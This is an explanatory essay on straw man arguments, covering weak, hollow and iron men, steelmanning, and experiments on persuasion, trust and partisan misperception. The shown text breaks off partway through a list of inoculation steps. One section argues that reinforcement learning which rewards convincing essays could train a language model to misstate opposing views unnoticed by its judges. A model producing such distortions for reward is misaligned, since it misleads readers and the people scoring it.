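# Straw man arguments as a persuasion tactic and their use by AI systems

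## The forms a straw man can take

A straw man argument refutes a view that the other side does not hold, or holds only in a different form, as if that refuted its actual view. The name compares the misstated view to a straw figure, which is easier to knock over than a person. The English logician Isaac Watts complained in his *Logick* of 1724 about disputants who dress up an opponent's opinion as they please and then triumph over "images of straw of their own making". Textbooks took longer to list the tactic as a fallacy, and Stuart Chase's *Guides to Straight Thinking* (1956) was probably the first to do so. The term now covers several different moves, including one in which the critic quotes the other side accurately.

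A basic straw man has two parts, a misstatement of somebody's view and a refutation that depends on the misstatement. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, call these the form and the function. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, describes them as steps in which the critic sets up the straw man and then attacks it as if it were the opponent's position. The first step can occur without the second, as when the question "Why do you want to ban cars?" sets up a straw man before anyone has argued anything. The attack may also be sound but aimed at a conclusion that nobody defended.

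A reader cannot identify a straw man from the critic's text alone, so people who first learn of a view from its critics cannot tell whether it has been misstated. Stevens (2021) points out in *Fooling the Victim* that the critic's own words may contain no error; the problem appears when someone compares the restatement with a more accurate understanding of the original. Aikin and Casey (2017) conclude in *Straw man* that the only way to detect the misstatement is to know the correct statement.

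Dictionaries tend to define a straw man as an intentional misstatement, but Lewiński doubts that it has to be intentional. Dropping that condition lets a reader compare the original text with the restatement without first deciding what the writer meant to do, which is especially useful for AI-generated text, where intent is hard to establish.

### Misstating, selecting and inventing

Suppose a city council proposes charging drivers to enter the centre at peak hours, with an exemption for residents on low incomes. Supporters say that fewer cars would let the buses run on time and make the air along the main roads cleaner, and that the money would pay for more buses. They admit that some people who do not qualify for the exemption will pay more to get to work. A critic sets out to answer them.

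The straw man version might be: "These people want to make every resident pay to drive into the centre, whatever they earn. A hospital cleaner on the minimum wage would lose hours of pay every week. No decent city does that to its workers." This is quite a good objection to a charge without exemptions. It works here only because the critic left out the exemption, under which the cleaner would pay nothing. A mistake that the refutation doesn't depend on, such as getting the starting time wrong by half an hour, would be an ordinary error, not a straw man.

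In the weak man version, the critic correctly refutes an argument that someone really made. The critic goes to a public meeting, where one enthusiastic supporter says the charge will end childhood asthma in the city. The critic quotes this word for word, explains that asthma has many causes besides traffic, and announces that the case for the charge has collapsed.

Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, extended the textbook definition to cover a second form. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarizes their distinction. In the representation form, a critic misrepresents the strength of an opponent's particular argument. In the selection form, the critic chooses a relatively weak opponent to answer, and so misrepresents the strength of the opposition in general or the state of the whole debate. Aikin and Casey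 call the selection form a "weak man".

An accurate quotation can mislead because listeners generally assume that a speaker has picked relevant material. If a critic answers only one argument, they take it to be the other side's best, or at least a typical one, without the critic having to say so. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) illustrates this with the movement for eating locally grown food. Its defender offers several independent reasons: local farming needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, the food does not travel across the country, and the money supports nearby farms. The critic replies that the fuel savings from shorter transport are tiny and that the movement is therefore ludicrous. The critic may well be right about the fuel, but refuting one reason would be enough only if the reasons depended on each other. Here each supports the conclusion separately, so the others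 still stand.

Checking for a weak man therefore requires different evidence than checking for a straw man in the narrow sense. A reader needs the text of the proposal to catch the missing exemption, but catching the asthma trick requires knowing what supporters in general say and which of their reasons they rely on most.

In a hollow man, the critic invents a view and attributes it to no specific person: "Some people in this city think that anyone who owns a car should be ashamed of it. They would put a toll on your own driveway if they could." Aikin and Casey say that phrases like "some say" are often a sign of this form, because they hide who the opponent is and so protect the speaker from a charge of lying. Their example is a 2012 newspaper column by Peggy Noonan. She wrote a speech in which "some left-wing men" claim that their support for abortion rights entitles them to insult women,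 but she named no one who had said anything like that.

Vague attribution does not prove that an opponent is invented, though. American presidents customarily don't name their opponents in the State of the Union address, but those opponents exist. The difference between a hollow man and a weak man can also be small. In a large enough city, somebody probably does think that car owners should be ashamed, and a critic who finds that person and responds to them is attacking a weak man rather than a hollow one.

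### Improving a view beyond recognition

A restatement can also make an argument stronger than it was. For example, a councillor might defend the charge only by saying that she hates sitting in traffic. A friendly columnist then reports that she "has shown that each peak-hour driver imposes a delay on all the others, and that a charge equal to the cost of that delay makes everyone better off. Her critics have no answer to this." The councillor never made that argument, so her critics had no reason to answer it.

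In what Aikin and Casey call the iron man, one speaker puts forward an indefensible position or argument and a second speaker replaces it with a defensible one, often for the benefit of an audience. In their clearest case, from a television interview in January 2012, Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's refusal to raise taxes fitted with the record of Ronald Reagan, who had raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan ever had. A blogger then defended Cantor with a different and much more defensible claim, that tax rates were far lower at the end of Reagan's time in office than at the start. Improving Cantor's position in this way created a straw man of Stahl, because it made her question look badly informed although her facts were right.

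They accept the practice in principle. Truth is more likely to come out when each side faces a strong opponent, so it makes sense to build one when none is available. Beginners and groups that are rarely heard may also need charitable interpreters. If a student says that nobody could choose principles of justice while knowing nothing about themselves, a teacher can fairly turn this into a point about how social relations shape people, and the student learns how to put it better next time.

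Where they do find fault, they offer four rough signs:

- the argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful even after repair;
- the repair would take more time than the discussion has;
- answering this speaker would encourage more badly formed arguments;
- the repaired version makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

Most of this list concerns how people should spend their time in a discussion. Only the last item is about what people end up believing, and it could be broader, because the friendly columnist's readers come away with a false idea of what the councillor thinks even if she has no critics.

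Aikin and Casey's cases, some real and some invented, show that these forms exist and how they work, but not how common each one is.

### Harsh readings and false ones

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's influential theory of argument, pragma-dialectics, treats arguing as a joint effort to resolve a difference of opinion by testing each side's position. One of its rules for reasonable argument, the standpoint rule, requires an attack to relate to the standpoint "that has indeed been advanced by the other party", in the 1992 wording that Oswald and Lewiński use. Younis (2026) explains the reason for the rule in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*. When an attack has nothing to do with what the target put forward, the two sides talk at cross-purposes and their original disagreement remains unresolved. The rule's wording covers only standpoints, but Younis and others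 extend it to the arguments behind them.

The rule forbids the straw man about the cleaner and the hollow man about the driveway toll. It is harder to apply to the weak man, because a supporter did make the asthma argument. Whether the critic broke the rule depends on whether "the other party" means the person at the meeting or everyone who backs the charge.

People don't restate a view in exactly the same words, so a test is needed to separate paraphrase from distortion. Lewiński borrows an example from an experimental study of French speakers, in which Barbara argues for more support for young parents because having a child brings a lot of financial charges. If Alexandre reports her as saying that having a child can be a financial weight, he has changed her words but kept her point. If he reports her as saying that it means financial ruin, he has exaggerated. If he reports her as saying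 that it is only about the money, he has drawn an inference that her remark does not support.

Oswald and Lewiński test for a straw man by contextual plausibility. A critic does not commit one if the context allows the reading, meaning that it stays within the commitments others can fairly hold the speaker to. They treat charity as optional, and consider an uncharitable reading acceptable as long as it is plausible.

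So the critic can call the city's proposed charge a tax on drivers, even if supporters dislike the word, because the payment is compulsory and the council collects it. Calling it a ban on cars goes too far. The difference between "the charge will put small shops out of business" and "supporters want to put small shops out of business" is subtler. The first is an objection, which may be right or wrong. The second presents an effect the critic predicts as the supporters' aim, though none of them has said they want this.

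A critic's latitude in interpreting an opponent also depends on the setting. Lewiński sorts settings by how precise an interpretation they demand and how constructive they expect people to be. A criminal trial is precise and critical, while a medical consultation is precise and constructive. Political debate is critical but less precise, and family dinner conversation is imprecise and constructive. The same plausible but ungenerous reading can be tough, fair questioning in court and a straw man in a classroom. Anyone who scores restatements for fairness has to decide which standard to apply, and two careful scorers could disagree simply because they chose different ones.

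Lewiński raises a deeper problem. An accusation of misrepresentation assumes that there is a "real position" to represent, and often there is not quite one. A job candidate who says he has written a number of books may never have considered whether that includes edited volumes, books with two co-authors, or a manuscript no publisher has seen. A committee member who counts only one book is disputing what it means to have written a book. The council's charge, with its exemption for low-income workers, could lead to a similar dispute. A critic who says it will still hit low-income workers, because nurses just above the threshold are poor by any sensible standard, is making a useful argument about what "low income" should mean. But straw men do occur in clear cases, as Lewiński agrees. Someone who calls the food bland has not called it inedible, and someone who proposes an exemption has not proposed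 to charge everybody.

### When a weak argument deserves an answer

Aikin and Casey place the fault in all these forms more in how the distortion is used than in the distortion itself. They hold that a straw man of any type is fallacious when it closes off an argument too early and when it wrongly portrays the opponent as incompetent. Without those two effects, the same moves can be harmless. A music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating, but may help her hear the problem. Logic textbooks contain whole pages of silly arguments attributed to no one, because the exercise is about the form of the argument and a real author would distract from it.

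Unlike the standpoint rule, their account explains what is wrong with the weak man even though the quotation is accurate. But it makes detection harder, because deciding whether a passage closes off discussion too early requires judging the whole exchange, while a misstatement can be found by comparing two texts.

It also explains when answering a weak argument is legitimate. In one of its dialogues, a woman mentions a blogger's claim that if gay couples may marry, nothing stops him from marrying his box turtle. She calls this a particularly bad argument but draws no conclusion about the other arguments. When a bad argument has many adherents and takes up much public attention, somebody has to refute it. If the asthma claim were printed on a leaflet in every letterbox in the city, a critic of the charge would be right to refute it.

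The other good reason to answer a weak argument is that the critic is answering the person who made it. Aikin and Casey complain that philosophers too often forget how regularly people must evaluate "just this argument from this arguer", even where a better one exists. A critic debating the supporter from the public meeting should answer that supporter's point about asthma. In either case, the critic may not say or suggest that there is no other argument for the charge. The critic can usually avoid this by saying, "This is not the main argument for the charge, but many people believe it."

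### Faithful restatement and steelmanning

The best-known remedy for caricature is a set of rules that the philosopher Daniel Dennett published in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) and credited to Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints them. A critic should, in this order:

1. restate the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way";
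2. list points of agreement, especially any that are not common ground for everybody;
3. mention anything learned from the target;
4. only then begin to criticise.

Younis notes that Dennett wrote the list from his memory of letters from Rapoport, and it differs slightly from Rapoport's own scheme. Rapoport's book *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) has successive chapters on "the assurance of understanding", "the region of validity" and "the assumption of similarity". The critic shows the opponent that they have been understood, identifies the conditions under which the opponent is right, and looks for what the two have in common. Dennett and Rapoport both expected this practice to make an opponent more willing to listen, which experiments can test.

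On Younis's close reading, Dennett's first rule asks critics to state a view fairly and clearly, not to strengthen it. Many people take the rule as an instruction to steelman, that is, to state the strongest form of a view before judging it, but Younis's reading is surely better. A faithful restatement attributes to people the commitments they have taken on and no others. The rule still leaves a loophole, because it imagines the target thanking the critic, and people may be just as grateful for a better argument as for a better wording. The councillor who hates traffic might be delighted with the columnist's version, but her approval would show only that she likes the argument now, not that she ever held it.

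People do not always like having their arguments steelmanned. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, quotes a 2017 remark by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky finds it unsatisfying to engage with steelmanned versions of his arguments because they "rarely resemble my actual views". He aims instead to understand and address the premises that matter most to someone's decisions.

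A faithful restatement of the case for the charge might read: "Supporters want drivers to pay to enter the centre at peak hours, with residents on low incomes exempt. They expect fewer cars, more punctual buses and cleaner air, and they would spend the money on more buses. They accept that some people will pay more to get to work." A steelman might add the economist's point that drivers delay one another. If the critic presents that point as an addition, nobody is misled, and voters in the city should probably hear it. If the critic attributes it to supporters who never made it, the steelman has become an iron man. When the supporters' own case is already the strongest available, steelmanning and faithful restatement give the same text. The Ideological Turing Test measures faithfulness by checking whether judges can tell a critic's statement of a view from a holder's own, so a brilliant steelman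 could fail it.

### Language models, reward and judges

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time. Developers then train it further to behave in ways they want. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or another program gives each answer a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

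The reward can only reflect what the scorer notices. Suppose a developer trains a model to write essays against the driving charge and rewards it when readers find an essay convincing. If those readers have never seen the proposal, the essay about the hospital cleaner may score as well as, or better than, one that deals with the exemption. Training would then favour the straw man without anyone having asked for one. This is an inference from how the method works, and experiments would be needed to show whether it happens in practice.

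Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares texts, to supply the reward during training or to evaluate a finished model's answers. A judge that receives only the critic's essay has little besides its training to check the essay against, and that training is unlikely to have covered one city's exemption for low-income residents in much detail. If the judge also receives the proposal and the supporters' own statements, it can at least check whether the proposal includes the exemption, how many supporters mention asthma, and whether anyone suggested a toll on driveways.

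## How a misstated view persuades, and when it fails

People who hear a critic describe the other side often have only the critic's account, like a judge model that receives only the critic's essay. They work out which view the critic is attributing to the opponents, then either accept that description or notice that something is wrong with it. Then they judge the refutation, and usually the critic too. A straw man can fail at any of these steps. A listener may remember the exemption for low-income residents, may miss it and still find the objection weak, or may accept the objection but think less of the critic.

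Researchers have run only a handful of experiments on how misstating an opponent's view affects persuasion. In those that measured persuasion most directly, it made little difference on average. In the one that also measured trust, it made the speaker seem less trustworthy.

### Why listeners accept a restatement

Checking whether a critic has described a view correctly takes effort, and most listeners make that effort only when something prompts them to. Oswald and Lewiński explain this with heuristics, mental shortcuts that ignore part of the available information and usually give a good enough answer with little effort. One such shortcut is to believe what other people say. The communication scholar Sally Jackson, whose 1996 account they build on, argued that listeners accept a claim unless it clashes with something they already believe or they distrust the speaker. Even listeners who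 start to examine a claim stop once the thinking takes more effort than they feel the issue is worth.

People can rely on shortcuts without being gullible. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that people constantly check what they hear, largely unconsciously, and call this epistemic vigilance. People check whether the speaker is honest and competent, and whether the message is consistent. They would notice if a critic contradicted himself within a sentence. But if they had never read the driving charge proposal, they would have little reason to doubt a claim that its supporters want every resident to pay, because they would know nothing that conflicts with it.

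A straw man can also mislead listeners earlier, before they evaluate the argument. They first have to understand it, which they do by filling in whatever the speaker has left unsaid. Oswald and Lewiński argue that many fallacies work at this stage. A speaker can make facts that would expose a distortion harder to bring to mind or less believable, and make facts that cast it as fair easier to bring to mind or more believable. Listeners then judge the refutation with the wrong view already in mind.

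Their main example comes from the Swiss parliament. In December 2008 Carlo Sommaruga, a deputy, proposed legally rehabilitating the Swiss volunteers who had fought Franco in Spain with the International Brigades. Swiss law forbids citizens to serve in foreign armies, and courts had imprisoned most of the volunteers when they returned. Another deputy, Oskar Freysinger, opposed the motion. He said that George Orwell, a well-known author who had fought in the Brigades' ranks, soon noticed that these people wanted a Stalinist regime and were as violent as the fascists. He then asked whether Sommaruga wanted to rehabilitate people who had fought one totalitarian regime to replace it with another.

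To make sense of that question, the audience has to supply the unstated premise that a Stalinist regime is totalitarian. Modern listeners do this instantly, so they are unlikely to ask whether a Swiss volunteer in 1936 saw it that way. The question also shifts attention from what the volunteers believed to Sommaruga, who now has to deny a fondness for totalitarians. Orwell's reputation makes the claim about the volunteers more credible.

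Oswald and Lewiński overstate one point when they say that nobody in the 1930s could have known what Stalinism was, since Orwell published an account of communist repression in Spain in 1938. Either way, Freysinger misstated Sommaruga's position, because a person can want to clear the volunteers' records without sharing their politics. He also made a factual error about Orwell, who served in the militia of the POUM, an anti-Stalinist party, and never joined the International Brigades. A deputy who did not know this had no particular reason to doubt Freysinger, which illustrates default trust. An analysis of the wording can't show how the deputies reacted.

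### Onlookers and the person misquoted

The person whose view a critic distorts is usually the hardest to fool. Stevens quotes the linguist Louis de Saussure, who holds that a straw man fails to persuade its target because "no one can be persuaded that she meant something" that she did not mean. A supporter who helped to write the exemption into the driving charge will easily notice that the critic has left it out, but someone who hears the critic on the radio has only the critic's version. For this reason Saussure, Aikin and Casey all think that speakers use straw men mainly to win over an audience, and Casey adds that the tactic works especially well when the victim is not there to respond.

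People who are present when their view is misstated can object, but Schumann (2022) points out in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* that they must first explain how the speaker misrepresented them. In a short debate, this may leave them little time to defend the view they actually hold.

Stevens accepts that onlookers are usually the ones fooled, but argues that people can also fall for straw men of their own views, for instance when they lack the words for what they mean. In one of her examples, set in the early 1970s, Susan leaves her job because of what people would later call sexual harassment. Without that term, she can give her father only a confused account of what happened. He answers that every job comes with annoying people, and that this is no reason to stop supporting her family. Susan cannot say what is wrong with his description, so she accepts it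 and begs for her job back the next day.

Forgetting can have the same effect. People often reason carefully about a view and then remember only the conclusion, because remembering every step would be wasteful. A councillor who read several traffic studies three years ago may recall only that they convinced her. If a critic now tells her that she supports the charge because she dislikes cars, she may struggle to give a better explanation. Stevens considers such cases particularly harmful because the distorted version can replace the victim's own reasons and make them harder to recover later. Stevens's cases make this plausible but don't show how often it happens.

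### How wording affects acceptance

Readers accept some distortions more easily than others. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, tested this in three experiments in French. Their dialogues include Barbara and Alexandre's exchange about support for young parents. They found that:

- readers accepted a straw man more easily when it attacked the speaker's argument (children are expensive) than when it attacked the standpoint itself (young parents need more support);
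- readers accepted it more easily when two sentences simply stood side by side than when the connective *puisque*, roughly "since", joined them;
- readers accepted it more easily when it echoed something the speaker had said explicitly than when it echoed something the speaker had only implied.

A connective normally makes a text easier to follow, but *puisque* can also expose a straw man, because French speakers use it to introduce a reason that they attribute to someone else. "Let's raise the family allowance, since it is only about the money" therefore suggests that Barbara said it was only about the money, and a reader who looks back finds that she did not. In a talk at the European Conference on Argumentation, Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) reported that *comme*, another connective of this kind, also made straw men less acceptable. A speaker who wants a straw man to persuade would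 do better to leave the attribution vague.

In these studies, readers agreed less with a speaker who used a straw man than with one who paraphrased fairly. Schumann later reused 40 of the dialogues to test whether readers also notice that the two speakers disagree. She asked 37 French speakers how far Alexandre seemed to agree with Barbara, and 38 others how far he seemed to disagree. She then converted all the answers to one scale from 1 to 6, where 6 means full agreement. When the question concerned Barbara's proposal, the average was 4.42 after a straw man and 4.65 after a fair paraphrase. When it concerned her reason, the gap was wider, with averages of 4.04 and 4.65. It made no difference whether the question asked about agreement or disagreement.

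Schumann's conclusion that people are not easily fooled is a generous reading of these numbers. All the averages are above the middle of the scale, so readers on the whole thought Alexandre agreed with Barbara even when he was distorting her reason. This is probably because the example reply opens with "Let's raise the family allowance", which sounds like support unless the reader notices the sarcasm. A reader can also notice that two people disagree without noticing that one has misquoted the other.

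### When the straw man comes from the reader's own side

People tend to be less critical of arguments they like, so they might also overlook a straw man that favours their own politics and notice one that attacks it. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, tested this with 20 left-wing volunteers who were strongly interested in politics. Each read 30 pairs of arguments in which a second speaker answered a first. Twenty of the answers were straw men, half from the left and half from the right, and the other ten disagreed without distorting anything. In one pair, the first speaker asks for more help for refugees fleeing war, and the second objects to letting "anyone and everyone" into the country without background checks.

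After an initial memory task, the volunteers saw each argument for a little over seven seconds and then answered a yes-or-no question. After a straw man, the question described the first speaker's view either correctly or in its distorted form. The political side of the straw man did not reliably affect how accurately or quickly people answered, but they made more mistakes when the question used the distorted wording. Seremeta and colleagues conclude that the straw men left people's memory of the original view intact. The extra mistakes leave some doubt about this, because the distorted version may have partly replaced the original in memory, though people may also just find it harder to reject a false statement than to confirm a true one.

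Next, the volunteers rated the quality of every argument from 1 to 10, at their own pace and with instructions to ignore their personal views. They still rated left-wing replies 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones. They rated straw men 0.85 points lower than ordinary replies, whichever side the straw man came from. A reply's political side therefore affected its rating about four times as much as whether it was a straw man. The 0.85 points may overstate the effect of using a straw man, because the straw men and the ordinary replies dealt with different topics and may have differed in quality for other reasons.

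Finally, an interviewer asked the volunteers to explain each score. They mentioned the distortion in fewer than half of the cases, with no reliable difference between left-wing and right-wing straw men. The interviewer never asked about misquotation, so some may have noticed it but not mentioned it. Seremeta and colleagues think this unlikely for the right-wing straw men, since people who had just given an argument two points out of ten had every reason to list its faults. If they are right, readers can give a straw man a low score without being able to say what is wrong with it. But a sample of 20 is too small to settle this, and it can't show how right-wing readers would behave.

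### Effects on persuasion and trust

Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009), in *The persuasiveness of the straw man rhetorical technique*, ran one of the first experiments on whether the tactic persuades people. They asked participants to choose between two fictitious candidates for public office based on their statements, one of which contained a straw man for some participants. They told some people that the race was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one. As Younis reports, the straw man had no effect across the whole sample. It made the candidate who used it more popular only among people who thought the race was far away.

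This fits Jackson's idea that people stop checking once an issue no longer seems worth the effort. Younis reports that people in the same experiment who like to settle on an opinion quickly were more susceptible to the straw man, which would fit too, but another published summary of the experiment reports the opposite. The result about distant races is therefore more useful, though it still rests on a difference between subgroups, and such findings often fail to replicate.

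Younis ran the most thorough test so far, with three experiments of 200 people each. Younis preregistered all three, recording the hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants read six short dialogues about which of two charities should receive a donation. One dialogue compares a charity with low overheads to one that spends more on administration but achieves more per dollar. Speaker A gives two arguments for the first charity, and Speaker B answers with an argument for the second. Before this argument, B restates A's case accurately, misrepresents it in the same number of words, or does not restate it at all. The rest of the dialogue stays the same.

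Younis first checked that readers could tell faithful restatements from distorted ones. In a pre-test, 81 other people rated how accurately B had represented A on a scale from 1 to 7. The faithful versions averaged 4.88 and the distorted ones 2.54. Readers clearly saw the difference, although 4.88 is not far above the "undecided" midpoint of 4.

The first experiment measured trust with six pairs of opposites, such as dishonest and honest. In the second, readers rated how reasonable B's response was. In the third, readers reported how much the speaker had persuaded them and which charity they would choose for a $1,000 contribution. The table shows the estimated averages, all on seven-point scales. A higher number in the last row means a stronger preference for B's charity.

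| Rating of Speaker B | No restatement | Accurate restatement | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 4.72 | 4.76 | 4.37 |
| Reasonableness | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.08 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.15 |
| Choice of charity | 3.57 | 3.68 | 3.69 |

Misrepresenting A lowered trust in B by 0.39 points compared with an accurate restatement and by 0.35 compared with none. It lowered ratings of B's reasonableness by about twice as much, 0.74 and 0.67 points. Chance alone would rarely produce differences of this size. The differences in persuasiveness and in the choice of charity were much smaller, and none was statistically significant. Younis had predicted that misrepresentation would make B less persuasive, but it had no detectable effect either way. Compared with saying nothing about A's case, misrepresenting it is unlikely to have changed B's persuasiveness by more than about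 a quarter of a point in either direction.

Younis suggests that readers judged B's conduct and B's reasons separately. B gave the same argument for the second charity in every version, so readers who thought B had been unfair to A could still find that argument good. This explanation is sensible, but the design allows another one. B misstated A's case without refuting it, so the experiment tested only the first part of a straw man. In the city's debate, this would be like telling supporters that they want to charge every resident, then changing the subject without mentioning the hospital cleaner and her lost wages. Had B attacked the distorted view, the attack might have persuaded some readers, or it might have drawn more attention to the distortion.

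Restating A's view accurately raised trust in B by only 0.04 points compared with not restating it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. B also left A's arguments unanswered, and research on two-sided messages suggests that mentioning an opposing argument helps more when the speaker also answers it. Younis's participants only watched two other people argue, so the experiments did not test Dennett and Rapoport's prediction about how the opponent reacts.

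The lost trust could matter later, when the same speaker makes a claim that listeners cannot check for themselves. Younis mentions this possibility but measured only immediate reactions.

All of these experiments showed readers both the original view and the reply to it. This makes the straw man's effect easier to see, but it also gives readers information that a radio audience lacks. In theory, straw men should work best when the person being misrepresented is absent and the audience never saw the original view, but researchers have tested these conditions least. The results therefore probably underestimate how much a straw man can help a speaker whose audience has no way to check it.

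### Mistaken beliefs about opponents

Listeners who cannot see the original can still compare a restatement with what they already believe about the other side. If they think its members are extreme or foolish, an extreme or foolish version of its views will sound accurate. Schumann notes that Aikin, Talisse and Casey all consider the straw man particularly effective when the audience already thinks the target is weak. Seremeta and colleagues compare straw men to stereotypes, since both replace people's actual views with a simpler picture.

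Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, measured how wrong people can be about the other party's views. They asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans in the United States six questions about how much they value environmentally friendly products, then asked them to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, Republicans' answers averaged 3.73, but Democrats guessed 2.16. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, but the average Republican moderately favoured them. Republicans were much closer, guessing 3.96 for Democrats, whose answers averaged 4.15.

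Suppose a speaker tells a Democratic audience that Republicans don't care how their shopping affects the environment, and then refutes this attitude. A listener who would have guessed 2.16 has no reason to be suspicious, because the description matches what she already thinks. Someone who knew the true average might well object. Lira Luttges and colleagues did not expose anyone to a straw man, so this is an inference, but it follows directly from the idea that people check a message against their existing beliefs.

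Talking to members of the other party is an obvious way to correct such errors, but many people avoid it. In a separate study, 608 participants chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period of reflecting on their own death. On average, they were willing to think about death for 9.65 minutes to avoid talking to a live member of the other party, but for only 5.06 minutes to avoid a chatbot that represented that party. A minority with a very strong aversion to human opponents accounts for most of this gap, since the medians were 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, respectively.

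The 500 Democrats and Republicans who had made the guesses then talked for ten minutes with such a chatbot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short instruction to answer as a typical member of the other party and no script of positions. Afterwards, their guesses were 0.39 points closer to the truth on the five-point scale, and Democrats, who had started further off, improved more. Participants' warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from answering the same questions twice.

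Three further experiments did have comparison groups, and measured feelings and behaviour. In the first, 679 Democrats talked to a Republican chatbot, debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot, or played the video game *Space Invaders*. Those who had talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 out of 100 for warmth, compared with about 17 in both other groups. In the second, 1,069 people from both parties chose between talking to a real opponent and reflecting on death. The conversation was chosen by 67 per cent of those who had talked to a chatbot from the other side and 61 per cent of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

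Both chatbots exaggerated their party's distance from the other. When the researchers asked them the same six questions, the Republican chatbot averaged 3.08, compared with 3.73 for actual Republicans, and the Democratic chatbot averaged 4.58, compared with 4.15 for actual Democrats. Lira Luttges and colleagues reply that a guide only has to be less wrong than the learner. This explains the Democrats' improvement well, because the Republican chatbot's 3.08 is much nearer the truth than the Democrats' average guess of 2.16. It explains the Republicans' smaller improvement less well, because their average guess was already more accurate than the Democratic chatbot. Perhaps individual Republicans' guesses varied widely, and those who were furthest off had the most to learn.

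The third experiment tested how long the change lasts. Immediately after five minutes with a Republican chatbot, Democrats in a group of 1,104 felt 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans than those who had discussed cats and dogs. A week later, the difference was about one point and no longer statistically significant, although a combined analysis with participants from the earlier experiment still found a small effect. The researchers did not follow up on the guesses about environmental attitudes, so it is unknown whether the more accurate beliefs lasted longer than the warmth.

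## Weakened counterarguments in two-sided messages and inoculation

Speakers can try to persuade people without mentioning the other side. A supporter of the driving charge could write a leaflet about punctual buses and cleaner air and leave out every objection. This would rule out a straw man, since nobody can distort a view without mentioning it. It would also avoid introducing some readers to objections they had not heard before.

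But many readers will already know the objections and may take silence for ignorance or evasion. Others will hear them later from critics, in a more forceful form than they would have had in the leaflet. Answering objections is also part of arguing well. Under the rules of pragma-dialectics, anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it when asked.

### Answering objections and merely mentioning them

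Researchers call the leaflet without objections a one-sided message. A two-sided message mentions opposing arguments, and it is refutational if it also answers them. A refutational version of the leaflet might read, "Some low-paid workers earn slightly too much to be exempt, but the extra buses will give them a cheaper way to get to work." A non-refutational version would include the objection about low-paid workers but not the reply about buses.

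In 1991 the communication researcher Mike Allen published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, on how well one-sided and two-sided messages persuade. Refutational two-sided messages were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then non-refutational two-sided messages. Daniel O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis of 107 studies and 20,111 participants gave the same ranking. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), O'Keefe reports the averages as correlations, where 0 means the choice of message made no difference. Compared with one-sided messages, refutational messages averaged 0.08 across 42 studies, and non-refutational messages averaged −0.05 across 65.

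These effects are small. If half of all readers changed their minds, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that 54 per cent of those given the refutational leaflet did so, compared with 46 per cent of those given the one-sided leaflet. Raising an objection without answering it would lower the share persuaded by about five percentage points. O'Keefe found this reduction only outside advertising. Buyers expect sellers to hide flaws, so a seller who admits one may gain enough trust to make up for the flaw.

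O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same 107 studies together with meta-analyses of 29 other message design choices, such as whether to use humour. With both types of two-sided message combined, the average correlation was −0.002. The average is near zero because the gains from answering objections almost exactly cancel out the losses from raising them without answering them, not because mentioning the other side has no effect.

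The result of a new, similar study of two-sided messages would probably fall between −0.277 and 0.273, a range called the prediction interval. The next experiment could therefore easily favour either version by a much larger margin than the averages suggest. Most other choices were just as unpredictable, as 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included both positive and negative values. Accounting for one further condition, such as the type of audience or message, hardly helped, since 90 of the 93 resulting intervals still included both. A campaigner who answers objections can expect a slight advantage on average, but can't count on it for any particular leaflet.

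O'Keefe concludes from the 1999 results that answering objections is both good conduct and good persuasion. But a message counts as refutational if it attacks any opposing argument. A leaflet that answered only the claim that the charge is a secret plan to ban cars would qualify, even though it avoids every objection serious critics raise. The 42 studies may well include straw men and weak men, so their average can't show whether a faithful restatement persuades better than a distorted one.

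O'Keefe mentions a finding that the quality of a message's arguments affects how persuasive it is more when people think harder about it. A speaker with poor arguments therefore has little reason to encourage careful thought, and the same is probably true of a speaker with a poor account of the other side.

### How inoculation works

The studies of two-sided messages mostly measured opinions straight after the message. The American psychologist William McGuire was more interested in what happens later, when people hear the other side for themselves. In the early 1960s he developed inoculation theory, which proposes that a weakened counterargument can prepare people to resist a strong one, much as a vaccine containing a weakened virus prepares the body to fight off the real one.

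Inoculation theory assumes that people protect their beliefs by avoiding opposing arguments. Someone who has never heard an argument against brushing their teeth will be very confident that it is a good idea, but will have no answer ready if a scientist seems to show otherwise. McGuire compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment. Giving these people more arguments for brushing would not help much, because they see no need for any.

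Inoculation is supposed to work in four steps:

1. **Threat.** People realise that somebody could attack their belief, either because a speaker warns them or because they come across an objection.
2. **Weakened counterargument.** The speaker mentions one or more arguments against the belief, without developing them.
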